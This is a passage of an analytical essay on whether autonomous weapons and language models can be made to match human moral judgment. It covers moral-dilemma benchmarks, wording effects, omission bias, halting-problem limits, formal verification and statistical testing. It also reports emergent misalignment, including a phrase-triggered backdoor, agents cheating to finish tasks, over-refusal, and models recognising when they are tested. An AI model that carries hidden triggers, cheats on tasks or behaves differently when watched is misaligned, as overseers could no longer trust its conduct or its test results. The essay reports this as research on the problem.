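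A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be exaggerated. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1 and a model rates them −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is perfect. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 good, bad and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. A drone that had to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain would need to get the size of its ratings right as well as their order.

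A new version of a model can also reverse a preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers by 70 points, and the next one favored pedestrians by 70. Nobody seems to have intended the reversal. If a weapon's maker replaced one trained network with another, tests of the old network would be equally poor evidence of how the new one would behave.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, asked whether larger models come closer to people. The study covered 75 model configurations, with between 270 million and about a trillion parameters, or weights. Takemoto treated the nine preferences as coordinates and measured the distance D between each model and the human average:

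D = √( Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)² )

Here mᵢ is the model's preference on factor i and hᵢ is people's. Distance fell with the number of parameters S roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. To halve the distance by size alone, a developer would need about a thousand times as many parameters (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type, but this result covers a short period because nearly all of the models were released in 2024 and 2025.

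The human average is an odd target, given how much the countries in the original experiment differed. A model's judgments could move closer to that average while moving further from those of people in a particular country.

The method also has a more basic problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to such dilemmas changed when the tester merely relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2", the labels bin Ahmad and Takemoto used, to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the morals of language models do not hold up. This sensitivity to labels casts doubt on the figures for individual models, although it is harder to see how labels alone would produce the steady improvement with size.

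These tests also force a choice between two options, when a sensible agent might want a third. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let models hand Moral Machine decisions to a person, and they did so in 68 to 100% of cases. That is reassuring in one way, since people disagree about these cases. But an operator whose drone asked for help nearly every time would have to make nearly all its decisions, and nobody could answer in time if a vehicle was seconds from a convoy. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared compromises proposed by people and by models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than people on all five criteria, including whether those involved would cooperate. So forced choices may make models look less capable than they are, because a model that can only choose between firing and holding fire cannot propose halting the convoy.

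### Saying no to both questions

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models have a stronger version of this bias. The first of its four studies, described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 people from a representative American sample and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models responded more altruistically than the people to the conflicts, and usually preferred doing nothing in the dilemmas.

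The second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answered "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. People's answers changed much less with the wording of the question. A third study, with 491 people, found the same difference in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

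A bias toward inaction would not necessarily make a weapon safer, because what counts as inaction depends on what is already happening. Suppose a language model controls a drone and is asked whether to launch a missile at a house with a family inside. Answering "no" spares the family. But if the missile is already heading for the house and the question is whether to steer it into an empty field, answering "no" kills them.

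Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version without that training, or in a third version that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Developers had rewarded answers that people liked, and people rating one answer at a time would not have noticed that it contradicted another.

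*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In one version the friend waits for the driver's word, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that consistently favors a quick death would choose to give the word in the first version and do nothing in the second. Lee and colleagues counted a model as biased toward inaction only if it chose to do nothing in both.

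The share of pairs in which a model did nothing both times ranged from 6% to 55% across 13 models. Within each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate, and in the Llama family the rate dropped from 49% to 11%. Among the more recent models, the rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did nothing both times in only 6% of pairs, but it intervened both times in 23%, which is just as contradictory.

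These figures are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The eight main models averaged 30% on these scenarios and about 12% on the rejected ones. The study tested no people, so it doesn't show whether humans would be more consistent than the models.

Instructing the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the average rate from 30% to 14%, but instructing them to first imagine the situation with the default reversed raised it to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that an early "no" led the models to justify inaction.

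### The trolley problem, nine days apart

A question's wording can matter even more than these averages suggest. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reported that an OpenAI model built to reason before answering was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the wording.

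GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever. Most of its other replies to the first question were refusals or evasions, and Himmelreich thinks the request for advice had triggered a safety precaution. If so, a tester who counted those replies as moral objections would have mistaken a safety precaution for a moral judgment. One of the smaller models even answered yes to the lever question when the meanings of yes and no had been swapped.

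In the footbridge case, someone pushes a man to his death to stop the trolley. GPT-4o never approved of pushing him under any of the four wordings. The reasoning model o3-mini approved 2% of the time when the prompt only named the dilemma and 71% when the prompt described it. In the 42-country study, 81% of people accepted pulling the lever and 51% accepted the push. Under the neutral wording, GPT-4o also approved of the lever more often than the push, but its rates of 99% and 0% were both much more extreme.

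Himmelreich also found by accident that the same version of GPT-4o, given the same question, answered yes 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% on March 14. OpenAI may have changed a filter outside the model. An army could avoid that problem by running a frozen model on its own hardware. It could also keep the wording of its instructions constant, but not the wording of everything else the model would have to read, such as field reports.

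Testing the strongest versions of models can also be difficult. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) examined five models, including GPT-5.2, with a method that needs the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. The method excluded Claude, which doesn't provide those probabilities, and required switching off reasoning in the others. Because reasoning changes the answers, the results may not apply to the versions people use for hard problems.

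### Advice that people like

Models do very well when people rate their advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

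*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's, using 20 of his columns that appeared after the model's release. The prompt included one of his replies so that GPT-4's style would be similar. Readers who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices. Because ordinary readers might miss subtle errors, the study also included 17 academics and clergy. They preferred GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of choices, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

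In a second experiment, with 642 people, participants favored a human adviser in 72.6% of choices when they had seen no advice, 53.2% when they saw both pieces of advice with labels, and 46.3% when they saw both without labels. So people objected partly to the idea of a machine adviser, and they objected less once they had seen its advice. The Dutch defense staff who trusted an autonomous drone less than a human-operated one might also change their minds with experience, although an air strike is very different from advice about a friend's wedding.

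Ratings measure whether people approve of an answer after reading it, not whether they would have reached it themselves. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes such approval in an earlier study to the way models write. Raters preferred GPT-4o to a professional ethicist, but GPT-4o is one of the models that Cheung and colleagues found answering "no" to both versions of a question. A reader who sees only one of these answers may find it persuasive without knowing about the other.

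### Whose lives count for more

A model can be polite and thoughtful and still value some people's lives more than others'. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, but GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives.

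In the convoy rule, this would mean a separate k for each nationality. If k were 5 for an American bystander, it would be about 50 for a Japanese one, so the rule could allow an attack in one village and forbid the same attack in another. Few of the model's users would endorse that, and its developers probably didn't intend it.

The experiment has the weakness of other forced choices, since a model that regarded two lives as equal could express this only by splitting its answers evenly. Labels and wording can move answers here too. But Xu, Zhu and Yan also found significant biases in all nine models they tested, using 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people who differed in legally protected characteristics. The direction of the bias varied with the model and the dilemma. Models with publicly available weights had stronger preferences for marginalized groups, so a correction that reduces one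 model's bias could worsen another's.

### Requests that break the laws of war

Everyday dilemmas test a weapon's morality only indirectly, because the laws of war permit killing that would be murder anywhere else. Mavi, Gaitan and Coronado ran a more direct test in 2025, giving eight language models requests that explicitly violated those laws. Most of the models refused, though some explained their refusals much better than others, and a standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations. Requests in technical language or for computer code still exposed weaknesses.

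This result shows agreement with the law in its clearest cases. A person who asks in plain words for help attacking civilians has already identified the targets as civilians, so the system doesn't have to make that distinction itself. A military user is more likely to supply coordinates and ask for a flight path, and the system couldn't tell from that request that there is a school at the coordinates. Because technical requests are closer to military use than blunt ones, the systems' weaknesses on them matter more than the good overall result.

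A test of whether a model refuses unlawful requests also needs lawful requests for comparison. Suppose a test has 100 of each. A model that refuses everything, like a drone that never fires, gets all 100 unlawful requests right and all 100 lawful ones wrong. Testers who use only the unlawful requests cannot distinguish this model from one that understands the difference between lawful and unlawful requests.

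Proportionality is harder to test because even military lawyers may disagree about which attacks are proportionate. Testers could still measure a model's k, as they could a drone's, and compare it with the lawyers' range. If the lawyers' k ran from 3 to 8, a model with a k of 5 would be hard to fault, but one with a k of 0.5 would approve attacks that all the lawyers rejected.

### Answers and actions

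Even a model that answered every legal question correctly might not act on its answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro what is right, what people would do, and what the model itself would do in cases about whether to report someone. The answer to the third question is still only a prediction or a promise, since giving it does not involve actually reporting anyone.

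A model's answers give some indication of how it will act. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* cites research by Chiu and colleagues in which models' choices in dilemmas helped predict risky behavior. But the two models trained on the shipping charter talked about it in much the same way and then chose very different crews.

The gap could appear even where the right answer is obvious. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, cheats to finish a job. Nearly everyone thinks cheating is wrong, and a current language model can easily explain why, so the agent is unlikely to have cheated out of ignorance. More likely, training had rewarded finishing the task, and the agent's knowledge that cheating is wrong had too little effect on what it did.

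Even a low rate of such conduct would matter in a weapon. At a rate of 1%, a weapon would ignore its orders in about ten of every thousand missions. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so the rate could be higher in real use than in tests.

Training can damage a model's morality even when the training data never mentions morality. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering ordinary coding requests with code that had hidden security flaws. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, it recommended something harmful or said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. They called the effect emergent misalignment, and in a 2026 *Nature* paper they reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

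For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the user had requested the code for teaching a security class. That copy did not become broadly harmful. This suggests that the harm came from what the code implied about the assistant, which deceived its users in the first case and helped them in the second. The researchers also trained a version that behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the question, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

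This is a concern for any language model that a military retrains on its own data. Learning to plan lawful attacks might resemble the class on security, in which case the model's other behavior could stay the same. But if the training set included a few hundred unlawful attacks that nobody had marked as unlawful, the model might become worse at planning attacks and also less honest with its own commanders. The experiments used computer code and other narrow material, so they don't show which of these would happen.

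### From words to a camera

All these tests give the model a description someone has already written. Models have more trouble when they must find the important details themselves. Six leading models generally did better than people without special training on standard ethical vignettes, but worse on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

A weapon has to extract those facts from images, radar or sound. Suppose its camera system classifies each person correctly as a fighter or a civilian 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. In a street with ten people, the chance that it gets all ten right is

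0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So in four streets out of ten, even a flawless moral judgment would start from a false description. On a real street the errors would probably not be independent, because the same smoke or shadow can obscure everyone at once. Mistakes would then be rarer in clear scenes and more common in obscured ones.

Most weapons also contain no language model, so these tests cannot be applied to them. A missile that homes in on radar signals cannot answer questions about moral dilemmas. A drone's image network produces only a label and a confidence score. People made the moral judgments when they chose the labels, the training pictures and the confidence at which the drone may fire. To find out whether such a drone agrees with people, testers would have to show the same footage, including poor footage, to lawyers and the drone, and compare whom each would attack. They could not predict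 the result from a 92.8% match on everyday sentences.

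## What could count as a guarantee of agreement

A test score describes the cases in the test, but a guarantee has to cover cases that nobody has tried. Developers of the most advanced AI agents cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a publication of the UK government's AI Security Institute. But people mean different things by a guarantee. The maker of a drone might offer an army any of these:

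- A proof that covers every case. The drone will never fire outside its assigned area, whatever its camera picks up.
- A statistical bound. The army can be 95% confident that the drone misjudges fewer than one attack in 10,000.
- An assurance that failures will be rare, limited and correctable. The drone carries one small warhead, flies where there are few civilians, and stays on the ground after a mistake until engineers have found the cause.

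None of these guarantees that the drone agrees with human morality. A proof, for example, needs a written standard to compare the drone with. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, argue that one can prove an act moral only relative to an ethical theory, and that ethical theories conflict more often as situations become more varied.

### The saboteur's railway switch

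*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that even if everyone agreed on the standard, a machine could still be unable to follow it. In one of the paper's trolley problems, a saboteur is trying to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where people are working, and a bystander can stop her only by shooting her. The bystander doesn't know that the switch has rusted and won't move. Shooting her would be a mistake, but only because of that missing fact.

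That excuse doesn't apply in their last case. The saboteur now says she has reformed. She has written software to control the repaired switch, and she delivers it in person along with its code. A robot should release her and let her install the software if it would never send a trolley toward the workers, but keep her in custody if any input would make it do so. One choice is clearly right, and the code contains all the information needed to work out which, but no program can choose correctly in every such case.

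The reason is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

Suppose a program called Checker could always determine correctly whether any given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program as its input. Contrary first runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code. Contrary then runs forever if Checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of whatever Checker's answer is. That answer is always wrong, so Checker cannot exist.

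The saboteur can build this problem into her switch. She takes any program B and writes software that, given an input n characters long, runs B for at most n steps. The software sends the trolley toward the workers if B stops within those steps, and down an empty track otherwise. The step limit keeps the software from hanging, but it has a dangerous input exactly when B would eventually stop. A robot that could always tell whether such software was safe could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

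In the military version, computers drive all the cars, and terrorists have tampered with the software so that whole convoys crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the code. They must use lethal force if and only if the code is malicious. Englert and colleagues conclude that any such drone will fail in some cases.

### What the halting problem leaves possible

This result rules out a program that judges every possible program correctly, but a program could still judge many of them correctly and report the rest as undecided. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial. They add that even defining "most programs" is hard, because the definition depends on how one encodes the programs.

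The saboteur's case also depends on giving the robot only two options. If the robot could release the engineer but refuse to install her software until she proved it safe, it would never detain an innocent engineer, and no unsafe software would reach the switch. The railway would lose only some good software that nobody had managed to prove safe. Englert and colleagues recommend something similar for real machines, although they would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons at all. Producers would have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows.

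In the convoy case, a drone could test the driving software on one input after another and hold fire until it found one that triggered the malicious code. If each run of the software is short and the drone has unlimited time, it will eventually find every malicious program and never fire on an innocent convoy. But the convoy may crash while the drone is still searching, so this drone is limited by its deadline rather than by the halting problem.

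In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for building machines that people can check. They accept that no program can determine, for every possible AI system, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. But they argue that engineers can build a system from parts they have proved safe, using only operations they have proved keep the result safe.

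An ordinary neural network also does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so testers could in principle try every input. There are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel grayscale picture with eight bits per pixel has 800 bits, so there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible pictures, too many for any computer to test.

Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter, a separate program that checks each output against a standard before it takes effect and substitutes a safe output if the original fails. A filter could block any shot outside the drone's assigned area or after its mission ends, and engineers could prove that it always does so, as long as the drone's position reading and clock are accurate. A filter against firing on civilians would still depend on how the drone has learned to identify them. Melo and colleagues regard writing the standard as the main practical difficulty.

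If a system keeps learning in the field, a proof about its current weights may not hold once they change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no program can determine, for every system that modifies itself, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. A second AI supervising the first would not help, because it would have to be a general intelligence itself to audit one, and would then need its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

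That conclusion is too strong for most weapons, because engineers can limit what learning can change. If learning can alter the drone's image network but not its filter, a proof that the filter keeps the drone from firing outside its area will still hold after every update. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but a drone that hunts rocket launchers doesn't need general intelligence. There would still be no such proof for the image network.

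Englert and colleagues worry that a government might use their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. That would be a bad excuse, because the halting problem has nothing to do with a drone that mistakes a medic's knife for a weapon. Even where the problem does apply, someone chose to send a weapon that had to judge arbitrary code and could kill based on its answer.

### A verified robot and a hole in the ground

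Researchers have proved properties of the ethical choices of simple machines. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two people were also on the grid, and each had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole at every step. Before the robot moved, a component called a consequence engine simulated every available move and kept those with the least bad outcomes for the people. The robot could therefore bump into someone to prevent a fall, since a collision does less harm.

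They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. It proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that whenever the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never later believed that the person had fallen in. But it could not prove that nobody would fall, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and one of the people, and the robot could not get there in time.

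So the proof covered the robot's choices but not everything that happened to the people. An earlier version of the engine had run on small physical robots, some of which stood in for the people. When there were two people to save, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

These proofs also depend on what the robot believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that their system chose the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Even if a drone were correctly proven never to choose to attack people it believes are civilians, it could still kill shepherds it had mistaken for a launcher's crew.

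The written standard can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its developers programmed it with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed light to leave, so turning the lights on would have used a bad effect as the means to a good one, and the principle ruled it out. The developers did not foresee this result because they had not fully grasped the principle's conditions, and they could not agree on how to fix it.

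Dennis and Fisher therefore want to check both that the machine follows its ethical theory correctly and that the theory gives the right answer in particular scenarios, for example that it always calls for evacuation when there is a fire. They think current methods may be unable to formally verify a system that has learned all its ethics from data, although testers can still use such scenarios.

### How many moral examples are enough

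Statistics can give a weaker guarantee for a learned system. Shaw and colleagues ask how many examples a machine needs before people can be confident that it has learned a moral rule. They use a standard result from learning theory:

n ≥ (1/ε)( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )

Here n is the number of labeled examples, ln is the natural logarithm, H is the set of candidate rules the learner could end up with, and |H| is the number of those rules. We tolerate an error rate of at most ε. We accept a chance δ of being misled by an unlucky set of examples, so our confidence is 1 − δ.

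The bound follows from the probability that a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, fits every example. Such a rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula.

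Suppose that twenty yes-or-no choices define a rule, so there are 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. For an error rate of at most 1% and 95% confidence, the bound asks for

n ≥ 100 × (13.86 + 3.00), or 1,686 examples

Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 69 examples, but neural networks have far more than a million candidates. For a small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, the same formula requires about 2.2 billion examples. Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer may be enough in practice, but nobody can guarantee that without knowing more about the candidates.

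The bound assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct. This assumption fails if the lawyers label two identical scenes differently, because no rule can match all their labels. It also fails if every candidate depends only on what a person is carrying, because the legal rule about taking part in hostilities depends on more than that. A wider set of candidates is more likely to contain the correct rule but requires more examples.

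Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by allowing every possible rule. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. For example, of the four rules that fitted the recordings of armed fighters and unarmed civilians, two would have the machine attack an armed shepherd and two would not. If all four are equally likely to be correct, any answer about the shepherd has a 50% chance of being wrong. To do better, the engineers need a reason to favor some rules before they see the data.

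The bound also assumes that each kind of case comes up about as often in the field as it did in the training examples. Even then, it limits only the overall error rate. If armed shepherds make up half a percent of the people a drone sees, the drone can misjudge every one of them and stay within the 1% limit. This is how the bound can hold even though the examples fit more than one rule. If the drone moves to a valley where a tenth of the people are armed shepherds, the bound no longer applies.

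Shaw and colleagues admit that finding a suitable set of candidates and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. As an alternative, they propose a group of machines that learn from one another and from people, giving more weight to those they trust. Under suitable conditions, the machines provably converge on a common set of principles, but those principles may still differ from ours. A machine in this scheme trusts others more when they act as its own principles recommend, so a swarm of drones that had all learned to attack anyone with a rifle would reinforce one another's mistake. Shaw and colleagues also suggest checking a machine's principles for contradictions, but the rifle rule is consistent and would pass.

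### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Testers can avoid the assumption about candidate rules by testing the finished system on new cases. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

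0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,400 in all to support the same claim. At 20 live exercises a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years. Retraining the drone would produce a different system, so strictly speaking they would have to start again.

Simulation is much faster, but its results apply to the battlefield only as far as the simulator resembles it. Someone also has to recognize each failure, and if the testers' lawyers would make the same mistake as the drone, they will record it as a success.

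The system's inputs in trials also have to resemble its inputs in use. AISI has found that current language models often recognize when they are being tested, so a weapon that used one might behave well in all 30,000 trials and differently in combat. A simple image network is less likely to recognize a test, but an enemy can still make combat differ from the trials by studying the drone and choosing the situations it handles worst. The failure rate in random trials is a poor guide to the failure rate in those situations.

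Even if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, an army that made 100,000 attacks would expect about ten failures. These might not be spread evenly, because drones with the same weights share the same weaknesses. If one drone mistakes a certain kind of ambulance for a missile carrier, the rest of the fleet will probably make the same mistake.

### Acceptable misalignment

Since neither proofs nor tests can rule out every failure, some researchers would rather make the failures tolerable. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, write about civilian robots that keep learning in homes, hospitals and museums. They list four challenges for anyone who wants to align such a robot with human values:

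- Authority: who may legitimately choose the values when not everyone can take part?
- Selection: a short list of values leaves a lot of room for interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- Change: people's values may shift after the robot has learned them.
- Technical realization: engineers may be unable to teach the robot the values in full, with their background assumptions and exceptions.

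From these they conclude that full alignment is impossible both in theory and in practice.

Most of the challenges describe things that might go wrong, such as the authority overlooking somebody's view or values changing without anyone updating the robot. These risks make full alignment hard to guarantee, but they don't make it impossible. If full alignment means satisfying everybody, then disagreement alone does make it impossible, but no human soldier could satisfy everybody either. If it means meeting one fixed standard in a narrow task, it can be achievable. For example, a mine with a reliable timer could perfectly meet the requirement to be harmless after thirty days.

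The claim is more plausible for the robots the paper discusses, which learn new behavior in settings that nobody can fully predict. The paper's practical advice needs only the weaker premise that nobody can rule out every failure. Van Lier and colleagues are also right that closer alignment isn't always more acceptable. A drone that wrongly holds fire in 1% of cases may be preferable to one that errs in only 0.1% of cases but bombs a hospital each time it errs.

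Van Lier and colleagues compare a robot to a playground. Children will sometimes fall, so the builders keep the structures low and the ground soft. The researchers consider residual risk, the risk that remains after such precautions, acceptable only if it is limited, justified and modifiable. They insist that a risk doesn't become acceptable just because it is unavoidable.

A risk is limited if the harm has credible bounds. The assessment has to consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the effects are reversible, and whether small risks could add up. Van Lier and colleagues say a low probability does not excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm.

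On a strict reading, this would rule out every autonomous weapon that might kill a civilian, because death is irreversible. But it would also rule out driverless cars and robot surgeons. A more workable reading is that the possible harm has to be small in scale as well as improbable. Some weapons could meet that condition. A ship's defenses that fire only at incoming missiles, far from other traffic, have few opportunities to kill a civilian. A drone with one small warhead and fuel for twenty minutes can do only limited damage, whatever it has learned. Van Lier and colleagues make a similar point about animals, which is that we know roughly what a dog is able to do even though we can't predict everything it will do. A thousand such drones over a city would be harder to justify, since one shared fault could kill hundreds of people.

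To be justified, a risk must also be fair. This depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. Van Lier and colleagues add that wide acceptance of a technology doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable, since the people affected may lack information or alternatives.

This is the hardest condition for a weapon to meet. Civilians under a drone have not agreed to the risk, cannot opt out, and may never find out whom to ask for compensation. The army that accepts the risk on their behalf is mostly protecting its own soldiers. A defender of the weapon could reply that the same civilians would otherwise face artillery, which might kill more of them. That would be a serious justification if the army had good evidence that artillery would kill more, and if it would otherwise have used artillery. It might instead have called off the attack, or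 it might use drones for attacks it would never have made with artillery.

Finally, a risk is modifiable if people can revise their assessment of it as they learn more. Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages, with people ready to change or stop the process. A military could similarly use an autonomous weapon first on a test range, then for missile defense at sea, and near civilians only much later, if at all.

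People can revise the assessment only if they find out about mistakes. An army may never learn that the people its drone classified as a "launcher crew" were shepherds, whereas a museum hears about it when its robot knocks over a visitor. Englert and colleagues would require autonomous machines to carry a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, with digital signatures to prevent tampering. The log would help investigators reconstruct what the drone detected and did, although it would not by itself correct a false classification. Even a perfect investigation could only help prevent later mistakes, not undo the deaths the weapon had already caused.

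### Failing less often than people

Vallor and Bekey propose a standard that is easier to measure. Ideally, developers would let a learning machine operate in the real world only when it fails markedly less often in controlled settings than the average person doing the same task. Shaw and colleagues ask only that a machine do at least as well as people, and they think it is unfair to demand perfection from it when we don't demand it from ourselves.

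The human standard can be much easier to meet than a fixed target of 1 in 10,000. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack civilians in one of every 100 decisions, and the army wants a drone that does so less than half as often. Testers would need about 600 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the drone's rate was below 1 in 200. But they would first have to know the soldiers' rate. Armies don't count their unlawful attacks reliably, which also makes it hard to test Arkin's argument that robots could behave better than soldiers. Testers could give soldiers and drones the same simulated scenes, but soldiers are less tired and afraid in a simulator than in combat.

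A lower failure rate can also lead to more deaths if the machine acts more often. If soldiers make 1,000 decisions and are wrong in one of every 100, they make ten wrongful attacks. If drones make 10,000 and are wrong in one of every 200, they meet the standard but make 50 wrongful attacks, five times as many as the soldiers.

An average also doesn't show who suffers from the mistakes. If soldiers' errors harm all kinds of civilians and the drone's harm only shepherds, the drone could be safer overall but much more dangerous to shepherds. Van Lier and colleagues' conditions address this because they cover who bears the risk and how bad the harm could be. But they set no numerical threshold that a weapon could clearly fail to meet, so an army could declare its own risks limited and justified. The two approaches work better together, because a weapon that did worse than soldiers would fail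 the comparison however well its owners justified it, and one that did better on average could still fail because of the people it endangered.

Neither approach gives an army a way to bring a learner to the required level if it can improve only through real use. Vallor and Bekey raise this problem with driverless cars, which may need to practice among pedestrians who never agreed to take part. They write that a utilitarian might accept some injuries now for safer roads later, while a follower of Kant would consider it fundamentally wrong to sacrifice people without their knowledge. The pedestrians may someday benefit from the safer roads, but civilians who die while a drone is learning get nothing from its later improvement, and the people it spares may live in a different country and be caught in a different war.

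## Which values a weapon should follow, and what it may be allowed to learn

Somebody has to choose the standard that proofs and tests compare a weapon with. General kindness can't be a weapon's goal, because kindness alone doesn't determine whom the weapon should hurt or spare.

A drone designed to do as much good as possible for everyone, including enemy soldiers, might never fire, or it might fire at people its army never meant to hurt. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, points out that an impartial machine would have no reason to favor the side that built it, and might calculate that killing its owners would do the least harm overall. It might even weigh the war against hunger, disease and global warming. Engineers could narrow the goal to the good of their own side, but then the drone would have no reason to spare enemy civilians.

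Lin and colleagues tie a soldier's virtues to the soldier's role. Good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman because it helps him do his work. By the same reasoning, having no conscience could be a virtue in a hitman, so they add that a true virtue must also contribute to human flourishing. A weapon's role therefore needs limits from outside it. Three standards could supply them: the commander's orders, the laws of war together with the rules of engagement, and morality itself.

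### Ten minutes before the ceasefire

A ceasefire will end the fighting at noon. At 11:50, a drone finds six enemy soldiers filling water bottles at a stream, miles from the front, with no civilians nearby. Its commander has ordered it to attack any enemy soldiers in the valley until noon. Killing them would gain nothing.

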